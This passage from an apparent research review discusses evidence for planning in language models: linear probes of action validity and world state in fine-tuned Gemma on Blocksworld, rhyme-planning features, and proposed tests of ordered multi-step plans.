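In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) tested whether a model that has learned to write complete plans keeps track of what its actions do. They trained Gemma 2 9B further on two classic planning problems. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges blocks into a given stack, moving one at a time. In a simplified version of Logistics, it delivers packages by plane. After training, the models that wrote only actions solved about 99% of new problems of the sizes seen in training.

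Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random step, added each possible next action in turn, and trained linear probes to predict whether that action was valid. In Blocksworld, for example, picking up a block that has another on top of it is invalid. From the middle layers onwards, the probes had F1 scores near 1.0.

Other probes predicted the state of the world after each action. They were perfect at predicting whether the robot arm was empty, but poor at predicting which block was on top of which. This may be partly because most pairs of blocks are not stacked, which leaves few positive examples. Still, a stacking plan has to change facts of this kind, and representing them requires binding two blocks to different roles, because "A is on B" and "B is on A" contain the same parts and differ only in which block is on top.

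The results from the models' outputs differed from the probe results. Emami and colleagues measured how often a model assigned every valid next action a higher average probability than every invalid one. The table shows the Blocksworld results for three kinds of training data. The first two results columns cover problems with three to five blocks, as in training, and the last covers problems with six.

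| Training plans | Problems solved (%) | Valid actions all ranked first (%) | Solved with six blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random valid moves | 97 | 80 | 0 |
| Random moves without revisiting a state | 99 | 36 | 53 |
| Plans from a conventional solver | 100 | 9 | 59 |

The model trained on the solver's plans had the lowest ranking score but did best on the larger problems. A low ranking score therefore does not mean that a model cannot plan. The solver's plans contain only useful actions, so training on them does not teach a model to assign a high probability to valid but pointless actions. The probes show that this model still represents which actions are valid.

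Probes can decode validity even from a model that plans badly. On problems with six to ten blocks, the validity probes still worked well for all three models, including the one that solved none of the problems. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose actions.

Their probes used the activations at an action already in the text to predict whether the action was valid or what the world would be like afterwards. This is relevant to the second condition in Bush and colleagues' definition, predicting the consequences of a plan, but it does not show whether the model had a plan, for example whether it had chosen its fourth or fifth action before writing the first.

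### From a planned word to an ordered plan

The planned word is still the best-supported example of a reusable part of a plan in a language model. When Anthropic's researchers injected features for the same word into different poems, the model often wrote a new line that led up to that word. Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features seem to represent the word itself, whether or not the model is planning to use it. In Smolensky's terms, the word is a filler that can occur in many plans.

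However, a planned word and the words leading up to it make at most a two-part plan, and perhaps only a one-part plan. The model could store only the last word and work out the others as it writes, much as Kobayashi and colleagues' networks worked out each movement towards a single active subgoal. It would then have no order to represent, because it would be storing only one item.

Qwen3 also represents rhymes in parts, with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant of a sound such as "-ayed". These features correspond to parts of one target sound, not to steps towards it.

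A four-line poem with an ABBA rhyme scheme would be a better test, because at the end of the second line the model still has two rhymes to complete in a fixed order. Researchers could look for both rhymes in the activations and try to swap them, to see whether the third and fourth lines swap rhymes too. The model would need to rely on stored rhymes, as Gemma-3-27B does, because the change might not affect a model that looks back at the earlier lines.

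The action probes for GPT-OSS-20B predict several steps, but the separation between the steps comes from the probe, as it does for the arrows decoded from the Sokoban network. There are only 1,024 possible sequences of five moves, and many are unlikely on the way to a goal, so the probe's 3,000 training trajectories probably include the common ones many times. The test proposed for Sokoban, which leaves particular turns out of the probe's training data, would therefore be useful here too. To show that the agent uses separate representations of the steps, researchers would also have to change the representation of one later move and predict the new route. This would require an intervention that works on this agent without simply changing its input or output.
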